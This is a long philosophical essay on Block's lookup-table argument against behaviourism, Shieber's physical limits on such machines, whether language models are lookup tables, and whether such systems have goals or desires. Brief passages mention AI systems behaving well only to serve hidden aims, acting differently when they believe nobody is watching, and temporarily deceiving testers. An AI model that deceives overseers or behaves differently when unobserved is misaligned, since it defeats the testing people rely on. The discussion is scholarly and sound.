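The argument depends mostly on line 2. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers. But he considers the machine just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident produced it and nobody wrote the table, because its processing is still of the most elementary sort.

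Block's argument concludes only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, not that all intelligent beings must process information as humans do. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and then find that their minds work very differently from ours. To reason about an English sentence, for instance, one species might apply rules to the English words while the other first translates the sentence into a logical notation. Concluding that the Martians are not intelligent would be crude chauvinism, because their processing is different in kind from ours but not trivial.

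Block says the machine lacks "richness" of processing, and that richness perhaps has something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem-solving. He wishes he could say more, but he doesn't need to for a counterexample. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described such a machine in 1956, before Block's 1981 paper. It uses a kind of dictionary to look up the right response to any situation, including what has happened so far. They wrote that it would meet what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking without matching our usual idea of thinking. McDermott quotes their view that a definition must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", which is close to psychologism. Block's contribution was to use the example against the strongest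 behaviourist position he could construct, and to defend the argument at length.

### Whose intelligence is it?

A critic may object that if the lookup-table machine only displays its programmers' intelligence, so does every machine that people design. Block replies that his argument does not depend on this general principle. If engineers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as ours is our own although our parents worked hard to produce it. But in the lookup-table machine, a programmer thought of every reply, including any clever pun, for its place in the conversation.

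Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside, when we normally judge intelligence by what something can do. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves first against one and second against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, a trick he read about in a comic book. Once we learn how he does it, we stop treating his games as evidence of brilliance. We don't have to redefine intelligence to do this, because our ordinary concept already allows performance to mislead.

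The example of Jones is not enough to support Block's conclusion. His games show that a performance can be misleading evidence of intelligence, but he would soon fail against a single opponent, so a behaviourist can say that he lacks the relevant capacity. The machine, however, would pass any test that lasts an hour or less. We can call it unintelligent only if we share Block's judgement that looking up a reply in a table, however large, is not thinking.

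McDermott challenges that judgement. Suppose scientists one day build a computational model of a human mind, which we must accept is possible unless we think cognitive science is bound to fail. An automatic procedure could then transform the model into a table that gives the same replies. Programmers call this optimisation because the new program takes more space but does less work each time it runs. Nobody would have had to invent the replies, and McDermott thinks we should ascribe to the table whatever mental states we were willing to ascribe to the model. He suggests that our intuition goes wrong because we look at the simple search program and forget the table, which contains all the complexity.

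McDermott's case makes the toaster comparison look hasty. But it refutes Block only on the assumption that a transformation which preserves every reply also preserves the thinking, and Block would reject that assumption. A child who works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition and a child who reads 56 off a printed grid give the same answer, but only the first child adds. Someone who holds that thinking is a process will likewise say that looking up a reply in the table isn't thinking. Running the model to make the table may have involved plenty of thinking, but that thinking ended before the judge started typing.

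A critic can also ask what Block would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He isn't sure. He might say that "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans do, in which case the machine would be intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist would have to admit that God would exist in that case, but can remain an atheist. We have no serious reason to think that people do work like the machine. Nobody could have recorded a reader's objections to Block's paper long ago and inserted them into the reader's brain.

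### Is the fault in what the machine says?

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but denies that its internal processes are the reason. He attributes the lack to its linguistic behaviour and concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He takes from Wittgenstein the idea that, as far as psychology is concerned, the internal processes may be chaotic.

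This would undermine the step from line 4 to line 6, since the machine and the intelligent being would then differ in behaviour. It is hard to see how they could differ if behaviour means a system's outputs for each possible input, because Block constructs the machine so that those match. A behaviourist who wants to find a difference has to count something more as behaviour, such as the fact that somebody composed the words before the conversation. A behaviourist may find this fact more acceptable than facts about processing, since it isn't hidden inside the machine. But the machine that arises by cosmic accident has no such history, and it seems no more intelligent than the original. Anyone who gives up the appeal to history for this reason has to appeal instead to how the machine produces its words, which is Block's point.

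A behaviourist could still insist, on principle, on a wider notion of behaviour. But testers could then no longer establish that an AI system is intelligent from its inputs and outputs alone. They would also have to find out where the outputs came from.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block quotes an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's test takes 100 sentences. The number of strings is then

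(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller, since it needs only one reply to each remark. If the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, the tree has about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is still hopeless.

Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible. Behaviourists generally offered their definitions as accounts of what mental words mean, and one possible counterexample refutes an account of meaning, even if the laws of nature prevent anyone from building it. A behaviourist might instead say that the link between sensible replies and intelligence is a law of psychology. Block says the machine would still be a problem for this view, because the laws it would break are laws of physics. The machine could exist in a world with different physics but the same human psychology.

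This reply works against a definition of thinking, but Turing may not have been offering one. Jack Copeland, who wrote an introduction to Turing's paper, notes that Turing called his test a criterion for thinking and said elsewhere that he was not trying to give a definition. If Turing claimed only that whatever passes the test in our world does in fact think, then a machine that could exist only in a very different world is not a counterexample.

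Block's machine would be too large to exist, so we can ignore it when we judge whether an actual system is intelligent. It is still relevant to the question of what intelligence is.

Block also thought that something like his machine might be feasible. It would only have to do as well as a person, and people misread sentences, get bored and complain about endless tests. A designer could combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those in Weizenbaum's program. Block conceded that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but he thought they might postpone it long enough.

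### Tests with no fixed end

The programmers must know how long the test will last. So a critic may propose a test of random length, or define intelligence as the capacity to pass a test of any length. Block answers that no human would live long enough to pass a five-hundred-year Turing test, so a definition that required this would not count humans as intelligent.

The critic can try again by setting aside death, boredom and the limits of memory. Linguists do the same when they say that people can understand sentences of any length, even though nobody would live to hear the end of some of them. Under this idealisation, a person could converse forever but the machine could not. Block accepts this but says that the reply abandons behaviourism, because stating the idealisation requires saying that a person's language mechanisms would keep working if they had unlimited memory and suitable motivation.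 That distinguishes between parts of the mind, which behaviourism was supposed to avoid.

Setting aside only death doesn't help either. If people cannot erase old memories, their memory would eventually fill up and they would stop conversing, although they had been intelligent for centuries. If people instead remember only the last two hundred years, a machine might keep going indefinitely by looping through thousand-year conversations whose ends join up with their beginnings.

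### Intelligence without endless search

Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in 1978, in response to an earlier version of Block's paper. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a problem multiplies the work by, say, ten. Dennett therefore favoured amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that avoids this explosion. A machine that stores every conversation does not avoid it, and so would not count as intelligent under the amended definition.

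Block's most important reply is that adopting the amendment means accepting psychologism, since it puts a condition on how the system produces its answers. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If a system need only postpone the explosion until the test is over, some version of his machine may qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, humans may not qualify, because our own methods may also become unmanageable on long enough problems.

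Finally, Block calls the amendment ad hoc and predicts other counterexamples. He imagines a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It would keep solving the same equations, so a longer conversation would not cause a combinatorial explosion, but Block thought it arguably unintelligent. This example is much weaker than the lookup table, because the computer's processing is far from elementary and tracks in detail everything that goes on in a thinking person. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) reports that Block later said a related claim, about simulating a person's psychology, goes too far.

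Shieber denies that the amendment is ad hoc. He argues that the machine bothers us because it has memorised its answers, and that banning storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation is a precise way to ban memorisation. This seems right, but it does not address Block's main reply. A ban on memorisation is a condition on the inside of the system, and we still need to know whether anyone can check it from outside.

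### What a short test can rule out

Shieber accepts that the machine is logically possible, but he claims that passing a Turing test can show, with a tiny chance of error, that a system is not using a lookup table.

Shieber first has to infer a general capacity from a sample of conversations. A machine that types at random could pass one test by luck. But suppose a tester draws conversations at random from all the possible ones, and say that a system has the general capacity if it would respond sensibly in more than half of them. Shieber calculates that a system without the capacity has a probability of less than *e*^(−*k*/16) of responding sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* sampled conversations. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

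He then asks how much a table would have to hold. Each further bit of information in what the judge might say doubles the number of cases, so a table with *N* bits of storage can cover conversations of only about log₂ *N* bits. To find the largest possible *N*, Shieber imagines storing one bit in every region of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest size at which storage could make physical sense, throughout the accessible universe. This gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. The longest conversation that such a table could cover contains

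log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 670 bits.

English carries about one bit per character, or five bits per word, so 670 bits is roughly 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute.

The result hardly depends on the details, because the word limit grows only with the logarithm of the universe's storage capacity. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would rise to only about 800 words. Shieber also rejects Block's suggestion that a table might fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. According to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside can be divided.

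A table the size of the universe would also be too slow for conversation, since light would need billions of years to cross it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that the limit on the test's length is about 37 seconds if the travel time of signals is ignored. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if travel time is counted, because the storage must be close enough for a signal to reach it in time. For a machine with a radius of one mile that stores a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds. Shieber concludes that a test short enough to fall within the limit would not be a Turing test.

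The calculation assumes that the judge may say anything. A table can do very well on questions its makers expected, and Shieber warns of demonstrations in which the tester keeps to topics the system can handle. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards cannot tell whether this happened. The transcript alone is therefore weaker evidence than the same conversation is for the judge, who knows how she chose the questions.

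Shieber's argument is compatible with Block's. Block shows that the capacity to respond sensibly does not logically guarantee intelligence, and Shieber shows that physics rules out the particular machine Block used to prove this. Shieber also says that he hasn't shown the Turing test to be sufficient for intelligence, since some other argument against it might succeed. His 2007 proof assumes that the system is no bigger than the universe. *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* removes this assumption by accounting for the time signals need to travel. The argument still relies on the laws of physics, which limit how much information a system can store and how fast it can retrieve it. Conversation with a system can't establish this premise, though it assumes about as little about the system's internals as any such premise could.

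### Could a language model be a lookup table?

For language models we can use a much tighter limit than the size of the universe. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 100 tokens is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰.

A large model in 2026 could realistically have a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which means there are about 10⁴⁵⁸ possible 100-token prompts for every parameter. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but if 100 tokens make about 75 words, then at five bits per word 2³⁷⁵, or about 10¹¹³, prompts in total read like ordinary English.

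Even very short prompts are too numerous for the model to store a reply to each. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token prompts, so the model can't store even one bit for each. A model a million times larger could store one bit for each four-token prompt, but not for each five-token prompt.

A language model is not Block's machine, because it has too few parameters to store a separate entry for every prompt that fits into its input. It must therefore handle many different prompts by some common rule. We know this partly from its number of parameters, which is a fact about its internals rather than its behaviour.

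The calculation doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Weizenbaum's program also replies to anything anyone types, and it needs only 200 lines. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses the suspicion that language models store the answers to a great many questions and use shallow heuristics to adapt them to new prompts. Such a model would resemble the hybrid of small trees and tricks that Block thought someone might build. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly says that a model that memorises patterns in its training text and repeats them would amount to a lookup table, though one learned by the model rather than written by programmers. That table could be small enough to store, since it would cover patterns and not whole conversations.

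To find out whether a model works like this, researchers have to test it on problems unlike those in its training data or examine how it computes its answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* finds plenty of evidence that language models generalise robustly to new questions. The second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) surveys both kinds of evidence and concludes, with some qualifications, that the models are more than approximate lookup tables. This suggests that Block's reason for denying that his machine is intelligent doesn't apply to them. They could still lack intelligence for another reason, since Block never claimed that looking up answers was the only way to lack it.

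## Whether the lookup-table machine wants anything

Even if Block is right that a machine that looks up all its replies has no thought or reason, it doesn't immediately follow that the machine wants nothing. On one definition, intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires that change in suitable ways, so something could have desires but lack intelligence because those desires never change. A newborn presumably wants milk long before it can reason about anything.

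Block left desire aside partly because he was arguing with computer scientists who liked Turing's test. They wanted machines that could reason and solve problems and, as he notes, weren't interested in making machines that believe or desire. So we need a separate argument against the view that wanting something just is behaving, in every possible situation, as a being that wanted it would.

### From intelligence to desire

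Take the corridor robot that follows its charger around the building by looking up each movement in a table of camera images. Here is an argument that it wants nothing:

1. The robot responds to every possible input just as a robot that wanted to recharge would.
2. A system desires something only if some state inside it plays the part of a desire.
3. No state inside the robot plays that part.
4. Therefore, the robot desires nothing.
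5. Therefore, behaving in every possible situation like a being with desires is not sufficient for having them.

Line 1 is true because of how the team writes the table. They can take a robot that everyone agrees wants to recharge, work out what it would do after each sequence of images, and copy the answers into the table. The table robot will then go round obstacles and ignore the charger when its battery is full.

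To assess line 3, we need to know what a desire does. The same desire leads to different actions when combined with different beliefs. Suppose a robot stores a map and the destination "charger". It turns left if the map shows the charger on the left, and right if it shows the charger on the right. If an engineer changes the stored destination to "post room", all the robot's routes change at once. In the table robot, one entry pairs a sequence of images with a left turn, another pairs a different sequence with a right turn, and nothing connects the two entries. To make this robot seek the post room, the engineer would have to rewrite every entry where the two destinations call for different movements.

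The robot can keep its place in a tree of possible histories, and this place is a real internal state that lasts and guides what the robot does, much as a desire would. If the robot finds a door locked, it moves to a branch on which all its later movements avoid that door. But its place fixes the response to every later input all at once, so we can't pick out one part of it as the desire for the charger and another as the belief that the door is locked. The charger-seeking places have nothing in common except what the robot would do from them. Counting that as a desire goes back to identifying the desire with the behaviour.

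Line 2 is the most controversial premise. A behaviourist can accept lines 1 and 3 and still conclude that the robot wants to recharge, because they think a desire is a disposition and doesn't need a state of its own. The main reason to accept line 2 is that we use desires to explain behaviour. We expect a single desire to account for the left turn on Monday and the right turn on Tuesday. In the table robot, two unrelated entries account for them. This is a good reason to think that the robot lacks what we usually mean by a desire, but it won't persuade someone who never thought that desires were causes.

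### The wrong desire and no desire

In a footnote, Block denies that his machine is just another perfect actor. A perfect actor has one combination of mental states and behaves as if it had another, whereas the machine "has no mental states". (Elsewhere in the paper he says that the machine "pretends" to be intelligent, but he puts the word in quotation marks.) He doesn't argue in the footnote that the machine lacks mental states, but the argument above can support that claim for desires.

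Block also mentions people who do what the machine does. Someone who understands only English could memorise replies in Chinese, and a man with a photographic memory could carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation by memorising replies supplied by a team of philosophers. Suppose the English speaker types, in Chinese, that he would love some tea, with no idea what he has typed and hoping to go home. A judge who concludes that he wants tea has credited him with the wrong desire. But he does have desires, and if he memorised the replies in order to seem clever, by Block's standards he also has thought or reason.

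Now suppose the judge gets the same sentence from the machine and concludes that it wants tea. If the machine has no mental states, the judge has credited it with a desire it doesn't have, and the machine has no hidden wish to go home either.

Some people worry that an AI system behaves well only to serve some other aim. The lookup-table machine does not support their case, since it has no other aim. It gives us a reason to doubt that a well-behaved system has any goal at all, and this separate worry may call for different evidence. For example, if testers let a system believe that nobody is watching, they may find that it wants something other than what it seemed to want. The same test would not show whether the system is a complete lookup table, because the table would also contain the responses of an agent that believes nobody is watching.

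Learning that a system is not a lookup table removes one reason to doubt that it has goals, but doesn't show what its goals are, if any. A language model has too few parameters to store a reply to every prompt, so it isn't a lookup table, but it could still want almost anything, or want nothing for some other reason.

### A body run from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a case directly about belief and desire. As Byrne recounts it, a computer on Mars controls a human body without a brain, which Peacocke calls The Body. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals, which specify what a typical human would do given a certain past history and current stimulation. The Body therefore behaves exactly as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke concludes that it has no propositional attitudes (states such as believing that it is raining or wanting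 it to stop) and is "just a Martian marionette".

Byrne considers this verdict debatable. He also thinks the Martians' evil intentions and the distance to Mars are inessential and misleading. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside The Body, he says, our considered opinion about The Body's mental life should not change.

This seems right, and it makes Peacocke's example less independent of Block's than it first appears. An ordinary marionette obviously has no desires, and the desires of the puppeteer pulling its strings explain its movements. But no Martian needs to decide what The Body does once the conditionals are in place. With the computer inside the skull, The Body is a lookup-table robot made of flesh. The case is still useful because it concerns desire rather than intelligence, but anyone who denies that The Body has desires needs something like line 2 to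 support that claim.

Byrne is interested in the example because it might threaten interpretationism. Suppose we said that The Body has no beliefs or desires because thinking beings control it. Before judging The Body, an interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians think. But the Martians might be marionettes of the Venusians, who might be marionettes of the Plutonians, and so on. The interpreter could not settle any of these cases without first settling the next.

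The problem disappears if the puppeteers are inessential. An interpretationist can then let the interpreter know that a list of conditionals produces The Body's movements, since this fact about its insides can be stated without mentioning anyone's beliefs or desires. So interpretationists could agree with Peacocke. But Byrne notes that Dennett and Davidson both think the interpreter doesn't need to look inside the subject's head.

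### Accepting the machine and the marionette as thinkers

Cameron (2013), in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines*, accepts that Block's machine and The Body are both thinkers. She defends a form of interpretationism on which a being has a thought if and only if it can be interpreted as having it, and she counts desires as thoughts. Both systems can be interpreted as having desires, so on her view both have them.

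Drawing on work by William Child, Cameron considers three ways an interpretationist might respond to the two examples. One is to reject them as physically impossible, and another is to say that the machine and The Body have the wrong sort of history to be thinkers. She prefers the third, which is to accept them as thinkers and argue that we shouldn't trust the intuition that they aren't. She won't add a further condition to exclude them, because she thinks this would mean giving up interpretationism.

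Cameron's thesis starts with an example that shows why someone might accept such strange thinkers. Human explorers reach a planet called Analog and discover that its inhabitants have beliefs and desires. If having desires requires a particular kind of internal organisation, no amount of trading and talking with the inhabitants can guarantee that they want anything. The explorers would generally have to look inside them too. Cameron hopes to avoid both this result and chauvinism about beings built differently from us.

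The worry about the explorers' knowledge seems less serious than it sounds. Cameron grants that, even on her opponents' view, behaviour can be strong enough evidence to make the explorers' conclusion reasonable. The explorers can also ignore, in practice, the possibility that they have met lookup tables, since Shieber calculated that even a table the size of the universe could not keep up an open-ended conversation for a minute. Someone can therefore deny that The Body has desires without doubting that other people have them.

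Cameron still thinks that what goes on inside a being is relevant, because it is evidence of what the being would do, and on her view what it would do settles what it thinks. She discusses a cosmologist who cannot move any voluntary muscle and whom doctors have wrongly diagnosed as comatose. Brain activity is good evidence that the cosmologist is thinking, and Cameron says this is because it shows a potential for behaviour. If doctors gave the cosmologist an implant that let her move a cursor, she could tell them about the fate of the universe.

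The two sides disagree about whether a desire requires anything more than interpretable behaviour. They agree about what the machine would do and how it works, so no further fact about the machine will settle their disagreement.

### Two players of noughts and crosses

Block's machine is too big to build, but one could build a lookup table for a simple game. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first reads the board and the rules and chooses its move by minimax. It works through every way the game could continue, assumes the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second looks up its move in a table that covers every board. Each of the nine squares holds a cross, a nought or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683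 boards, and the table would easily fit on a phone.

The two programs make the same moves, but Shah finds it intuitive that only the minimax player is goal-driven. He suggests that they differ in how they respond to new situations. If we reverse the rules so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the minimax player will still play perfectly, while the table player will lose to almost anybody.

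For example, suppose that it is X's turn on this board:

| X | X | – |
|---|---|---|
| O | O | – |
| – | O | X |

There are three possible moves. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, minimax gives them these scores:

| Move | Ordinary rules | Reversed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Top right | 1 | −1 |
| Middle right | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom left | −1 | 0 |

Under the ordinary rules, X should play top right, which completes the top row and wins. Under the reversed rules, that move loses. X should play bottom left instead, because O must then either complete its own row and lose, or take the top right and let X fill the last square for a draw. The minimax player switches to bottom left when the rules are reversed. The table player has only one entry for this board, so it plays top right in both games.

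This difference is behavioural. The minimax player takes the rules as an input, and the two programs behaved alike only while the rules stayed the same. Their full dispositions were different all along. So a behaviourist can, without looking inside either program, agree with Shah that the minimax player is trying to win and the table player isn't.

We can turn Shah's example into a small version of Block's by giving the table player a second table for the reversed rules and a switch that selects the right table. The table player then needs at most 39,366 entries in total and makes the same moves as the minimax player in both games. We could do the same for any finite list of rule changes. Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. The enlarged table player meets this standard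 as well as the minimax player does in every game that its tables cover. If we still think that it isn't trying to win, our reason must concern how it chooses its moves.

Losing the reversed game also doesn't show that the original table player has no goal. Under the ordinary rules, getting three in a row first and winning are the same thing. A third program that searches by minimax but always treats three in a row as a win, whatever the announced rules, would make the same moves as the original table player in both games. The losing moves therefore fit a player that is trying to get three in a row just as well as a player with no goal. Shah considers the reply that the table player is trying to follow its own table, and says that such a weird, complicated goal perhaps shouldn't count. That objection doesn't apply to getting three in a row, which is a simple and ordinary goal.

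Changing the rules is therefore a good way to test whether we have credited a player with the wrong goal, but it can't show by itself whether the player has a goal. Altering the programs themselves may be more useful for that. The third program ignores announcements, but an engineer could edit the line that scores three in a row as a win, and its moves would change on every board where the edit matters. Editing one entry in the table changes the move on one board. This difference is in the structure of the programs, and no sequence of inputs would reveal it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

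Shah argues that searching through options is not enough to make a program goal-directed. For example, a program might search for actions whose names begin with the letter A. He also argues that search is not necessary, because many people are goal-directed without having a goal "baked into the brain" that they use to choose actions.

One reader of Shah's post suggested that creating the table, or even just specifying it, involves goal-directed behaviour. Shah agreed that some goal or desire picks out the table's moves from all the possible ones, but pointed out that this goal or desire need not be inside the AI system. The person who wrote the table presumably wanted it to win, but that doesn't give the table player a goal of its own. If the same table had come about by accident, it might not have served anyone's goal.

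### Shimi's case for a behavioural definition

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued that whether a system is goal-directed depends only on its behaviour in all environments. On this view, if a system with a big lookup table always behaves like a system with a tiny person inside, the two are equally goal-directed.

Shimi's argument starts from why AI safety researchers care about goal-directedness. They want to know whether goal-directed systems are more dangerous than others, and whether systems without goals could compete with them. How dangerous or competitive a system is depends only on what it does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems could be equally dangerous and equally competitive but differ in how goal-directed they are. Shimi thought goal-directedness would then not be a useful predictor of either.

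Shimi instead treated internal structure as a way to predict behaviour. Nobody can observe a system's complete behaviour, so researchers have to study its code or network to work out what it would do before they can judge how goal-directed it is. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* repeats this distinction between defining goal-directedness, which requires only the complete behaviour, and computing it, which requires the structure. Cameron treats the cosmologist's brain activity in much the same way.

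The argument from prediction doesn't work as it stands. The amount of petrol in a car helps us predict how far it will go, but two cars with the same range can have different amounts of petrol, and nobody would define the amount of petrol by how far the car goes. One of Shimi's critics made the same point about anger. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they are safe to be around, even though one of two equally angry people may be too tired to start a fight. The critic added that a behavioural definition of anger would miss important facts, such as that angry people fantasise about punching others and that people can pretend to be angry.

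Shimi replied that if he only wants to predict whether someone will punch him, he has no use for a distinction between real anger and a pretence that matches it in every possible situation. He is right, but this shows only that the distinction doesn't matter for that prediction. He conceded that his original argument probably failed, but still wanted to call two systems equally goal-directed if they would behave identically in every possible situation.

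Another critic objected that goal-directedness causes behaviour, so we shouldn't expect to define it by its effects. This fits an idea that *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds at the core of instrumentalist accounts, that a goal is what causes the behaviour associated with having it. The same critic pointed out that something can be dangerous without having goals, as a nuclear weapon is, and that AI researchers also need an account of human goals. To build a system that does what humans want, they need to know what it is for a human to want something.

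The critic who raised the example of anger also thought the lookup table was a poor guide to which concept of goal-directedness we should use, because two generally intelligent systems of realistic size that behave identically are probably doing much the same thing inside. Requiring the definition to cover infinite tables would be like a rocket engineer choosing a definition of length because it still works for objects moving at the speed of light.

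The critic preferred the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that searches through possible continuations of the game. One of its components, the value network, can play Go very well without this search. It would be hard to tell from their play that the two work differently, but knowing this helps us predict how each will play in positions where nobody has seen it play. Shimi could reply that this is what he means by using structure to work out behaviour. The example shows that we need internal evidence in practice, which he never denied.

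Shimi later restated his view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, where he calls some of his earlier ideas confused. He now makes the more modest claim that researchers need to better understand the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems can show. He argues that even people who prefer a structural definition need this understanding, because they would choose a structure that makes a system behave in a certain way.

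Shimi also denies being a behaviourist, since he is happy to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system from its behaviour and circumstances. He repeats that researchers will probably need to know about a system's structure to check whether it is goal-directed, because there may be no other tractable way to find out what it will do. He thinks the main way he could be wrong is if nobody can describe the relevant range of behaviours precisely.

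A reader objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically able to, for example to deceive people. Shimi answered that it must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. This is plausible, but it may happen too late to help testers, and he admits he isn't sure we can detect deception.

The restated view is easier to defend than the original, largely because it no longer rules out goals being internal causes. The dispute may also be partly about words. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if explanations that mention goals predict its actions better than other explanations do, whereas mechanistic goal-directedness concerns how the system works inside. A system can be goal-directed in one sense but not the other,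 just as a machine whose every step is fixed can emulate one that has several possible next steps.

On this usage, the robot that looks up its way to the charger is goal-directed behaviourally but not mechanistically. We need only the behavioural notion to ask whether the robot will push past people to reach the charger. Choosing a definition doesn't settle whether unplugging the charger would frustrate a desire, because that depends on whether a desire requires anything more than the behaviour.

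## Accounts on which behaviour settles what a system wants

Unplugging the charger frustrates a desire only if the robot has desires. Some philosophers think that behaving in the right way is enough for having a desire. Others think the system must also have the right experiences, but doesn't have to work in any particular way inside. We can compare these views by applying them to a thermostat, a machine that looks up its responses in a table, and a language model.

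### Belief and desire as dispositions

On a dispositionalist view, to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions. Robert Stalnaker's version, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, defines desire and belief together. Roughly:

- A system desires that P if it is disposed to do what would tend to make P true, supposing that its beliefs were all true.
- A system believes that P if it is disposed to do what would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were true.

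The supposition in the first definition allows for mistakes. If the corridor robot goes left because it wrongly believes the charger is there, it can still count as wanting the charger, since going left would take it to the charger if the belief were true.

Stalnaker defines belief in terms of desire and desire in terms of belief, so several combinations of the two may fit the same dispositions. Choosing between them requires a further constraint, such as charity.

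A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes the test fairly easily. It closes a switch when the room is colder than that and opens it when the room is warmer. We can credit it with beliefs about whether the room is too cold and what the switch does, and it then does what would bring the room to 20 degrees if those beliefs were true. A dispositionalist who finds this absurd could deny that closing a switch is an act. But if an act is something a system does because of its beliefs and desires, we need to know whether the thermostat has any before we can apply the definitions.

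If only behaviour counts, a robot that looks up its route to the charger in a table wants to recharge. Many dispositionalists also count dispositions to enter other mental states, such as forming a new belief on seeing a locked door. Stalnaker identifies these other states by their role in explaining behaviour. If playing that role only requires that ascribing the states makes sense of what the robot does, the table robot has them. If each state must separately cause part of the behaviour, the table robot lacks them, but then behaviour no longer settles what a system wants.

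A language model's acts are its outputs, which can depend heavily on the prompt. A model may haggle over every penny when told to play a miser and give its money away when told to play a saint. This behaviour fits a single lasting desire to follow the prompt, but it also fits two short-lived desires about money.

*AI Wellbeing* calls views like Stalnaker's narrow, and contrasts them with wide views, which also count dispositions to have conscious experiences. Wide views account well for desires that nobody can act on. Someone who wants a distant football team to win may have no way to help it, but she will be pleased or disappointed by the result. Wide views also imply that the thermostat has no desires, assuming it feels nothing. But on a wide view, behaviour alone cannot settle whether an AI system has desires unless it also settles whether the system is conscious. *AI Wellbeing* favours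 the narrow view here, arguing that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious.

### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, so we can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

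When we interpret people, we start by attributing familiar desires to them, such as the desire for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Dennett allows for stranger desires but thinks each needs a special explanation.

Dennett claims that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires, and that these are the ones the most predictive interpretation assigns to it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he had required only that ascribing beliefs and desires sometimes help explain and predict what a system does. Byrne finds hints in that paper that such ascriptions might be convenient but, strictly speaking, false.

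Dennett argues that his account doesn't count everything as having beliefs and desires. He considers the lectern he is speaking from, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. We would then correctly predict that it will stay put. But Dennett says we already knew this and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power.

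Dennett counts a thermostat as having beliefs and desires, but he attributes very little to it. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could be connected to a water tank or to the controls of a train. So we can say only that it believes that *something* is too *F* and wants it to be less so. Dennett then imagines giving it an eye that can see people shivering, enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to choose its own fuel and check the draught-proofing. Each addition makes it harder to use the device to control anything but the temperature of a room, and leaves fewer interpretations of its states. Eventually only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

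This makes the claim about the thermostat much less startling. The simple device and the enriched one both have desires, but the simple device's desire has almost no content. It also suggests that we can say much more exactly what an AI system wants if the system pursues a goal by many means and detects changes in its surroundings.

A remaining worry is that predictive power depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and beings much cleverer than us might predict people in the same way. Dennett discusses an example from Robert Nozick in which Martians calculate everything we do from the movements of particles. They can foresee how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares in General Motors. But Dennett says they have missed something real if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with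 the same effect on the market.

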